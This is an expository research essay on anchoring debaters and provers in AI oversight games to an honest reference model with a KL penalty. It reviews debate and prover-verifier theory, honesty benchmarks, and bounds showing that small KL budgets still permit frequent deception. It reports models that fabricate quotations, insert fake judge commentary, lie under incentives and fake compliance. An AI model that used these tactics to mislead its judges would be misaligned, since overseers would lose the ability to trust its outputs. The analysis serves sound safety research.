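# Anchoring trained debaters and provers to an honest reference model with a KL penalty

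## Oversight games, honest play and the KL penalty

An oversight game trains a language model on tasks whose answers nobody can check directly. The model argues for an answer before a judge, which may be a person or a smaller model, and earns reward when the judge sides with it. Debate and prover–verifier games are the two best-known kinds. Both assume that a judge who could not produce an answer, or check it unaided, may still be able to follow a good argument about it.

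However, judges make mistakes, and a model rewarded for winning their verdicts can learn to win by misleading them. One proposed safeguard penalizes the model for diverging from a second, fixed model that its developers believe to be honest. The penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers have used the same penalty for years when fine-tuning ordinary language models, mostly for reasons unrelated to honesty.

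### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first of these games. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Both agents can be copies of a single model trained by self-play, and after training the developers need only the opening answer.

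In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point she can settle, so she never has to survey every destination.

The case for honest play in debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with modest computing power who watches two perfect debaters can settle a far larger class of problems than the same judge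 checking answers alone. They also ran a small experiment with a classifier that named handwritten digits correctly 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the experiment guaranteed the easy checking that the central claim depends on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

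Current versions give the two players different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both Alice, who writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob, who writes a critique. A weaker model with frozen weights votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction r of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

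### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. The powerful prover sends a message in support of one answer, right or wrong, and a weaker verifier, which is penalized for every wrong decision, judges whether to accept it. On a yes-or-no question the prover always argues for "yes", so the players' interests coincide when the truth is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can ever convince it of a false one.

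*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models and school mathematics. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, the prover gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that do. A new verifier then learns from both kinds of solution before the next round. This training requires knowing which answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues deliberately trained without this information, because it is missing in the tasks for which people want oversight games.

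*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) drops correctness from the definition of a checkable prover, since a model may well get some problems wrong while giving sound, checkable proofs for others.

Anil and colleagues showed that whether equilibrium brings honesty depends on who commits first. They compared eight versions of their game, which differ in the order in which the prover picks a strategy, the verifier picks a strategy and the problem appears. In three of them, a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees such a protocol only in the two versions where the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem. If both players commit at once, a verifier that ignores the prover can also be part of an equilibrium, because neither player can set up a protocol alone.

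Irving and colleagues need every equilibrium to be honest, not just for honest play to be an equilibrium. The judge in the newer debate game is frozen, so in a sense it has moved first. But nobody chose its strategy by working out the debaters' best replies, so the favourable theorem does not cover it.

### Where winning and honesty part

Here, an honest response asserts only what the model's own evidence supports and is not built to mislead the judge. An honest response can still be wrong, and dishonest responses have already earned high reward in training. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without an opponent, she began inserting commentary written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this, and they earned high reward despite wrong answers. Bob, facing an especially weak judge, made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the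 question. With the ordinary judge, a prompt telling him to confirm correct solutions did not change what he learned.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a zealous defence attorney. Only Alice's first answer is used in deployment, so they think the protocol still works as intended if Bob lies. A penalty meant to keep both players honest is therefore stricter than this version of debate requires.

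Irving and colleagues anticipated much of the trouble. They conceded that training a model to be maximally convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They would not reward honesty directly, because nobody has a definition of it to start from and two agents sharing a reward could collude. They did not expect training to reach optimal play, so behaviour near the equilibrium is what matters, and they described their hope about that behaviour as far from a solid argument. They also sketched how training might leave honest play after finding it: both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise it, and then one starts lying again and wins. An equilibrium argument does not cover such departures. The case for an anchor is that it might keep the players near honest behaviour while the game is away from equilibrium.

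### What KL divergence counts

A policy is the probability distribution over responses that a model produces for each prompt. Write π for the policy in training and ρ for the reference policy, the fixed model that serves as the anchor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, with responses drawn from π:

KL(π || ρ) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / ρ(x) )

The sum is over all possible responses x, and the divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

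Suppose a prompt allows two responses, one candid and one misleading, and the reference gives the misleading one 1% of the time. Training raises that to 10%. The divergence is then

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

The order of the arguments matters a lot. KL(trained || reference) is large when the trained policy often does what the reference almost never does, but small when the policy stops doing something the reference does only rarely. Against the same reference, which misleads 1% of the time, a policy that always misleads has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, while a policy that never misleads has a divergence of ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. The reverse, KL(reference || trained), averages over the reference's responses instead. It would be infinite for the policy that never misleads, because that policy assigns zero probability to responses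 the reference sometimes gives.

The first direction is the right one for catching new tricks, but it is a poor guard against omission. If the reference volunteers the weakest point of its own argument in half of its responses, a debater that never does so but otherwise copies the reference incurs a penalty of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for the whole response.

The reference model is usually trained with the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that ordinary supervised training minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which penalises the model for leaving out anything the data contain. If the data contain bluster and evasion, a well-fitted reference will produce some of both.

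### The penalised objective and its optimum

The safeguard replaces "maximise the judge's reward" with

maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(π || ρ),

where E is the average over responses from π, r(x) is the reward that the judge's verdict gives to response x, and β is the penalty strength. A β of 0.1 means that one extra nat of divergence has to bring at least 0.1 of extra reward to be worth having.

This problem has an exact solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a compact proof. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

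π*(x) = ρ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Z is just the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/ρ(x)) + β · ln Z. Put this into the objective. The terms in ln ρ(x) cancel, and what remains is

β · ln Z − β · KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

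A response that the reference never gives keeps probability zero, however highly the judge would score it. As β grows, π* approaches the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, π* concentrates on whichever of the reference's possible responses the judge scores highest. For values of β in between, the odds of one response against another are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β).

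In a made-up example, a debater has three possible responses to a prompt. One is honest but hedged, one is honest and well argued, and one persuades the judge with a fabricated quotation.

| Response | Judge's reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hedged | 0.5 | 70% | 63.2% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Honest, well argued | 0.8 | 29% | 35.3% | 72.7% | 34.6% |
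| Fabricated quotation | 1.0 | 1% | 1.5% | 18.5% | 65.2% |
| Divergence from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 2.77 |

With the KL penalty coefficient β at 1, training barely changes the debater. At 0.1, the debater is much better at honest argument but also fabricates nearly one time in five. At 0.05, it usually fabricates.

No setting of β makes the fabrication rarer than it was in the reference. The same holds for any response the judge scores highest, because exp(r(x)/β) is then at least as large as its average Z, so the response's probability can only hold steady or rise. The penalty only limits this increase, so the game has to make the fabrication rarer by lowering its reward. If an opponent exposes the quotation and its reward falls to 0.2, then at β = 0.1 its probability drops below one in ten thousand.

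The formula describes an ideal end point for a fixed reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the target distribution may be one that no actual network can represent. In a game, the reward for each response also depends on the opponent, so each player's optimum changes as the other learns.

Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. In an oversight game, the evidence is a fallible judge's verdict, so a small β is worrying because it amounts to treating that verdict as nearly conclusive.

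### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) introduced the penalty to preference fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, crediting earlier work by Jaques and others. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, against a model of human preferences, and subtracted β · ln(π(x)/ρ(x)) from each sample's reward. They wrote that the term preserves variety in the output, keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid, and, when the task is to write in a given style, keeps the text coherent and on topic. Korbak and colleagues later explained the effect on variety. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect.

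The second reason is closest to the use here, because it also concerns a reward that goes wrong far from the reference. Yet even with the penalty, the summarisation models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the labellers' reliance on quick heuristics.

The same KL penalty remains the usual starting point, as in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). It also appears in oversight games, but in a minor role. Kirchner and colleagues subtract a KL term that pulls the prover towards its initial state, with the same small coefficient in every method they compare.

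### What the safeguard has to assume

Using this penalty as a guarantee of honesty takes more than the objective supplies. The argument needs five premises.

1. **The reference is honest.** It has to be honest on the prompts that the game uses and in the role of a debater with something to win. Since the penalty cannot push the judge's favourite lie below its rate in the reference, that rate is the best result to hope for wherever the judge stays fooled.

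2. **Closeness in KL implies honesty where it matters.** KL is an average over responses. The premise fails if a policy can keep the average low and still deceive on the few occasions when deception pays most.

3. **The result survives errors in the reward and in the reference.** The exponential in π* magnifies whatever the judge overrates. How badly depends on how large the overratings are and how often the reference stumbles into them. The reference, for its part, is only somebody's approximation of an honest speaker.

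4. **The result survives an opponent.** The derivation above has one player and a fixed reward. A debater faces another learner, which may pay a penalty of its own, and the equilibrium of the penalised game need not be that of the original.

5. **Someone can set β without honesty labels.** The table is easy to read because its rows state which responses are honest. In a real oversight game nobody has that column, and a lower β raises the judge's score whether the gain comes from better argument or better fabrication. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing such settings. Fixing β does not even fix the distance travelled: Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a chosen one.

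## Whether pretrained or supervised models are honest enough to serve as the reference

The KL penalty cannot make the lie that most persuades the judge rarer than it is in the reference model, so the safeguard depends on how honest the reference model is when it is trying to win a debate. Developers know much more about how often their models are right than about how often they are honest, and the two are easy to confuse.

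### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and pressure

A model is accurate if what it believes is true, and honest if it says what it believes. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Honesty is harder when a model has a motive to persuade than in ordinary conversation, because a model may report its beliefs faithfully until it has something to gain by misreporting them.

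To tell honesty from accuracy, researchers need to know what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions, and a lie as asserting something else when the audience is meant to believe it. By these definitions, a model that calls a flawed proof valid is honest but inaccurate if it believes the proof is valid, and lying if it has spotted the flaw.

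An anchor must above all stay honest when it has a motive to persuade, because every prompt in an oversight game gives it one. It also needs some calibration, because a debater that presents a hunch as settled goes beyond its own evidence. But a model can give well-calibrated probabilities when asked and still hide its doubts from a judge. An anchor does not need to be especially accurate, since the game is supposed to improve the answers.

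MASK measures something close to this. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a neutral question with a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times to check that the model's belief is stable. A language model then extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares them. The ten deployed chat models they list lied in between 26.6% (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (xAI's Grok 2) of examples. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

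Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). They infer that honesty depends more on design choices and fine-tuning than on capability. In a separate evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 86.5% accuracy and 69.0% honesty for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers therefore cannot pick an honest reference by choosing the most accurate model.

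Newer models can do much better. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, in which 18 models play customer-service agents. The test first uses a neutral question to check that the agent knows the customer is owed something, such as a refund. It then gives the agent a private business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time.

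MASK, by design, does not measure omissions. Since the KL penalty also does little to prevent omission, a debater anchored to a reference with a good MASK score could still learn from it to omit the weak point in its case.

### Purely pretrained models

A purely pretrained model is attractive as an anchor because it has learned only to predict text. No judge has rewarded it for being convincing, so it has had no chance to learn tricks that work on judges. However, it has learned to continue sales pitches and propaganda as readily as careful scholarship, and a debate prompt may well lead it to imitate people trying to win arguments.

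A pretrained model's behavior can depend heavily on what its training text says about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI systems, and had each choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, amounting to about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding a similar quantity about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

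The synthetic documents described situations like those in the main set, so a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, is a better test. On this set, the model trained with the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 6% of the time, against 40% for the ordinary model. The documents about misbehaving AI made no difference. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by changing only the last 10% of training, so a developer could improve a pretrained anchor with little extra training. But the scenarios cover power-seeking and other misconduct as well as deception, so these percentages are not rates of lying. Choosing between two listed actions is also very different from writing a debate speech.

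Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) test models in conditions closer to those of a debate in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Their models try to persuade a simulated listener to do something, such as view a house, while knowing facts the listener does not. They score each conversation by how far it moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth, and this score tracked human ratings of deception better than the four other measures they tried. The table compares Meta's Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning. Higher scores mean more misleading conversations.

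| Task | 8B, pretrained | 8B, Instruct | 70B, pretrained | 70B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The pretrained models are not consistently more or less honest than the tuned ones. They mislead less when selling a house, the task most like a debate with a side to defend, but more when giving nutrition advice. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the larger pretrained model may have scored well on the house task because it could not engage with the strategy. If so, it scored well because it lacked a skill that training in an oversight game would supply.

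### Models fine-tuned on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy example responses. The model can be honest if the people or models who wrote the examples were honest in similar situations. Even then, copying can introduce a new kind of dishonesty, because the model may learn to write with an expert's confidence without having the expert's knowledge. The model also differs from its demonstrators in ways that matter under optimisation.

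A small share of bad examples can matter too. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports the effect of mixing misaligned samples into otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data. With 1% of such samples, the honesty of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell by 25% compared with the original model, while that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by only 8%. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show how easily further training can damage an honest model but provide little evidence about pretrained ones.

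Fine-tuning does not erase the effects of pretraining, either. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same supervised training and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining text included well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

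There is little evidence that supervised models are more honest than models that have gone on to learn from preferences. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares how often supervised and DPO versions of models in two families fake compliance with a harmful request. The rates were 3.0% and 2.6%, which is not a significant difference. Abdulhai and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because they describe their Instruct models as supervised in one place and as trained with human feedback or similar methods in another.

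Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a supervised model as the reference for a KL penalty in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They made it by fine-tuning a chat model on the responses that a flawed labelling process preferred, including some lies that a lie detector had missed. Under some conditions, a strong penalty kept the model honest during later training, while a weak one did not. They note that the original chat model had already received honesty training, and that the results might differ for a model without it.

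### Models fine-tuned on vetted debates or proofs

The obvious improvement is to fine-tune only on debates or proofs that somebody has checked for honesty. In their house-selling task, Abdulhai and colleagues lowered an 8B Llama model's deception score from 0.42 to 0.37 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and to 0.25 with a filtered version of the data, without losing task reward, though each result had a wide spread of around 0.2. In KnownLieBench, fine-tuning on the more honest of several sampled responses also significantly lowered the rate of lying under a business incentive, but the experiment used only a few open-weight models.

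The checkers' easiest filter, keeping only debates in which the winner was right or proofs that reach the correct answer, may not teach honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned a model to say truthfully, when questioned, whether its previous answer was true. One test used difficult questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training examples matched the facts but contradicted the model's mistaken belief, the honesty it learned mostly failed to generalize to other situations. Most of that generalization returned when the examples matched the mistaken belief instead.

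So vetting should compare each claim with what this particular model believes. This is useful for oversight games because a checker can elicit the model's belief with neutral questions, so in principle some honesty labels are available even where correctness labels are not. In practice, MASK does this only for single yes-or-no or numerical facts, and its automated pipeline agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. A debate speech or a proof contains many interdependent claims, and the model may have no settled belief about some of them. An error rate of several percent would be worrying, because training can do noticeable harm when 1% of samples are bad.

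Proofs are easier to vet than debates because a checker can go through them line by line. But a proof with no false lines may still obscure its weakest step by surrounding it with trivial ones. Checkers can also vet only proofs for problems within their ability, so the reference's honesty on harder problems has to be extrapolated.

### Earlier deployed models

A model that a company has already released has a track record, because many people have used it and its developers have probably studied its failures. However, most deployed models were trained on the verdicts of human or automated judges. Such a model may have learned habits that pleased those judges, and a KL penalty toward it would not discourage those habits.

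The evidence on honesty also covers only the situations that have been tested. GPT-5.5 told no lies in KnownLieBench, even when the prompt instructed it to. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests seven deployed models on software development tasks, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 2.5% for what the benchmark calls active deception and 44.2% for passive deception. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.3% and 0%, although the two models' customer-service results were almost the same.

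*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports a similar result for lying in general. Across nine models, the rate of faked compliance had no significant relation to the rate of lying on MASK (r = −0.27, p = 0.49). A sample of nine could reveal only a strong relation, but a developer would need a strong relation to use one test to predict the other. Developers have to test any candidate reference model in the oversight game itself.

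### The prompt is part of the anchor

In the formulas for the KL penalty, the reference ρ(x) has no prompt, but a language model's probabilities always depend on one. The reference usually receives the same prompt as the model in training, and in many oversight games that prompt tells the model to defend an assigned side, whatever it believes, or to attack someone else's answer. An honest model that follows such instructions will produce falsehoods, and the penalty will then discourage the trained model from moving away from them.

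Suppose the same reference model critiques a correct solution under two prompts. It invents an error 90% of the time when told to find fault, and 5% of the time when asked neutrally whether the solution is right. A trained critic that always invents an error has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.1 nats, from the fault-finding reference and ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, from the neutral one. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty reduces the critic's reward by 0.01 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

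These figures are invented, but real models respond to instructions about as strongly. In KnownLieBench, the average rate of lying rose from about 25% to about 69% when the prompt told the agent to deny what the customer was owed and give a false reason. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with a distrustful customer, it rose from 9.4% to 87.5%. The prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not account for the whole increase.

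Debate experiments sometimes explicitly instruct a model to argue for something false. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent must defend an answer known to be false without expressing any doubt. The pressure can also be less direct. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats a model told to act as a salesperson and sell a product at any cost as having an implicit intention to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, one of which gives the model facts in private and encourages it to tell the user something else. A debater that has read a document the judge has not seen is in much the same position.

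Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the speaker intends to make someone believe a falsehood. An advocate arguing an assigned side may not be lying in this sense, because a judge who knows that the sides are assigned may not take either speech as testimony. An advocate could also make a weak case entirely out of true statements. These arguments defend a reference that selects from real evidence, but not one that fabricates quotations. And if the prompt forbids the reference to show doubt, its speeches don't indicate how doubtful its claims are.

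Another option is to let each debater choose its side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried this with four deployed models and 145 questions of opinion or morality. They recorded each model's usual answer, then described a judge likely to disagree and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched without the description. Letting a reference model choose its side therefore does not make it honest if the prompt reveals which side the judge is likely to favor.

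Carro and colleagues also found that models won more debates when they argued for what they believed, which supports the hope that lying is a handicap. But the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of the repeated debates on it, whoever was arguing, so the models may have won with their own beliefs partly because the judge shared them. Another model compared single speeches without being told which were sincere, and it rated the ones that argued against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, with human listeners, human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth but language models did not. So it is not safe to assume that a reference model will argue badly for falsehoods.

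Developers could give the reference a prompt that encourages honesty more strongly than the trained model's prompt does. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced deception in eight of 18 models playing a simple game of opposed interests. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8% with a system prompt asking for truthful answers.

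However, an honestly prompted reference does not fit every game. If a debater must defend a false answer, the reference would concede, and a strong penalty would push the debater to concede too, leaving the other side unopposed. The method suits games in which a model states its own answer, as Alice does in the protocol of Kenton and colleagues. It could also suit a critic if the rules let it report finding no error without being punished.

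### Whether a mostly honest reference is enough

No language model can be a perfectly honest reference, because softmax gives every response a positive probability, including deceptive ones. The argument for using a mostly honest reference is that the KL penalty keeps the trained model fairly close to it, so if the reference deceives once in a thousand responses, the debater should rarely deceive.

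However, optimisation most amplifies the lies that the judge rewards most, so the rate of lies that the judge would accept matters more than the overall rate of deception. The two rates need not rise together. The KnownLieBench percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a distrustful customer correspond to lies in six of 64 conversations when it had only an incentive, and in 56 of 64 when it had instructions. In both conditions, three lies succeeded, meaning that the customer missed the lie and did not get what was owed. These numbers are very small, but lying nine times as often produced no more successful lies for optimisation to amplify. In the same study, fine-tuning on graded deception made lies more successful in one setting without clearly changing how often the models lied under an incentive.

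An average deception rate over prompts can also mislead. A reference might deceive nearly every time on one question in a thousand and never on the rest. A test that reports only the average rate of 0.1% would not show that the anchor offers no protection on those questions.

With a well-chosen reference model, lies that would fool the judge may be too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. If a behaviour has probability p per response, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is about e^(−np). With p at one in a million, a test of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and a test of a million responses still has a 37% chance. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million responses with no such lies. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, a sample that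 almost always returns zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5's clean record under incentive in KnownLieBench is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on at most 192 conversations, which would be compatible with a true lying rate of about 1.5% even if they were independent. They aren't fully independent, because they reuse 64 cases at three levels of customer trust.

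Collecting three million responses is feasible, but judging them is harder. If a grader wrongly flagged one honest response in a thousand, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in this sample, while a reference that deceived once in a million would add about three real cases. Someone would have to pick out the real cases in a domain where people wanted an oversight game because they could not judge the answers.

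*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk of rare behaviours without waiting for them to occur. The method measures the probability that each test prompt will elicit a given behaviour, fits a line through a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolates to the worst prompt in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues tested it on two Claude chat models and their pretrained versions, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast for up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, which can be false in an oversight game because the opponent's speeches change during training.

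*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million chance could be estimated from six successive one-in-ten chances. This requires a score for how close each attempt came to the event.

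Both methods are easiest to apply when someone can write down the target in advance. The work on probabilities of 10^−5 to 10^−9 concerns a single word or word fragment, and Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword. Deception has no fixed form because it covers every misleading response that contradicts the model's own belief, including tricks no one has thought of. A lie detector could supply a score in place of a fixed target, but the estimate would leave out any deception the detector misses.

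Developers can compute the exact probability that the reference model assigns to a particular deceptive response, however small, without sampling. If training has produced a new trick, this would show how unlikely the reference was to produce that wording. But somebody must first recognise the response as a trick, and the total probability of all its other wordings would remain unknown.

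## How a small KL budget can buy consequential deception

Suppose developers establish through testing that their reference model deceives the judge in one of every million responses to some kind of question. The safeguard's second premise is that a trained policy close to this reference in KL divergence will be almost as honest. A short calculation shows how much deception that closeness still permits.

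### An inequality for deceptive responses

Sort all possible responses to a prompt into two groups, deceptive and not deceptive. Let p be the probability that the reference gives a deceptive response, and q the probability that the trained policy does. The trained policy's probability for any one deceptive response is q times the response's share of the deceptive group, and the same holds for the reference with p. Putting these products into the definition of KL divergence splits it into three parts:

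KL(π || ρ) = d(q, p) + q · (KL within the deceptive group) + (1 − q) · (KL within the other group),

where d(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

No KL divergence is negative, so dropping the last two parts leaves

KL(π || ρ) ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This guarantees a limit on q that anyone can compute from p and the divergence, without knowing anything about the judge or the reward. The same information can't give a tighter limit, because a policy can reach this one exactly. It does so by deceiving with probability q and matching the reference's distribution over outputs both when it deceives and when it does not.

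If p is one in a million, a budget of 0.1 nats allows q to reach about 1.2%. The first term is then 0.0119 · ln(11,900), or 0.112, and the second is −0.012, so they sum to 0.1. A policy within this budget can therefore deceive about 12,000 times as often as the reference. The table gives the highest rate of deception for other budgets and references.

| KL budget per response | Reference deceives 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
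|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| Cost of always deceiving | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats | 20.7 nats |

The last row is ln(1/p), the value the inequality gives when q is 1. If p is one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, or less than 0.03 nats per token over a 500-token response. A developer who tracks only the average divergence per token could easily conclude that the run is harmless.

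The permitted rate of deception depends weakly on the reference's own rate, p, because p enters only through its logarithm. At a budget of 0.1 nats, making the reference a million times less deceptive, from one deceptive response in a thousand to one in a billion, lowers the permitted rate from 3.7% to 0.7%. This also makes it less of a problem that very rare deception is hard to measure, because an estimate of p that is wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the permitted rate by a much smaller factor.

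How much deception a KL budget allows also depends on what the budget covers. If a debater may diverge by 0.1 nats in each of ten speeches, it has 1 nat for the debate. If the reference deceives in one debate in a million, that is enough for the debater to deceive in 9.5% of them. If the budget is instead averaged over prompts, the policy could copy the reference on almost every prompt and deceive every time on the remaining 0.7%, with an average divergence of 0.1 nats.

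### From a budget to a penalty strength

A training run with a fixed β has no set budget. The divergence settles wherever another nat stops being worth its price. Suppose the judge gives deceptive responses a reward that is higher by g than the reward for the rest. The optimal policy derived earlier multiplies the reference's odds of deception by exp(g/β):

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp(g/β).

In this example, the gap is 0.5, which would mean four more of the judge's eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' game, and p is still one in a million.

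| β | Rate of deception at the optimum | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.04 | 21% | 2.4 nats |
| 0.03 | 95% | 12.8 nats |

Deception becomes as likely as not when exp(g/β) cancels the reference's odds against it. Solving for β gives the threshold

β = g / ln((1 − p)/p),

which for small p is almost exactly the reward gap divided by ln(1/p). Here it is 0.5/13.8, or 0.036. The change around this value is abrupt, because the exponent g/β grows quickly as β falls. A developer who finds 2% deception at β = 0.05 and lowers β slightly to get better arguments could end up with a model that deceives most of the time.

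The gap g and the threshold also vary between prompts. On a question where the judge always rejects the honest answer and always accepts the lie, g is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.072. At β = 0.05, the policy then deceives 99.8% of the time, compared with about 2% at the same β when g was 0.5.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the same formula for the probability of a benign event, in which a model that has started a harmful answer turns back. Rewarding the model for turning back adds a constant to the log-odds that it does so, so the reward needed depends on how likely the base model already was to turn back. In an oversight game, a judge that rewards a lie raises the log-odds of that lie in the same way.

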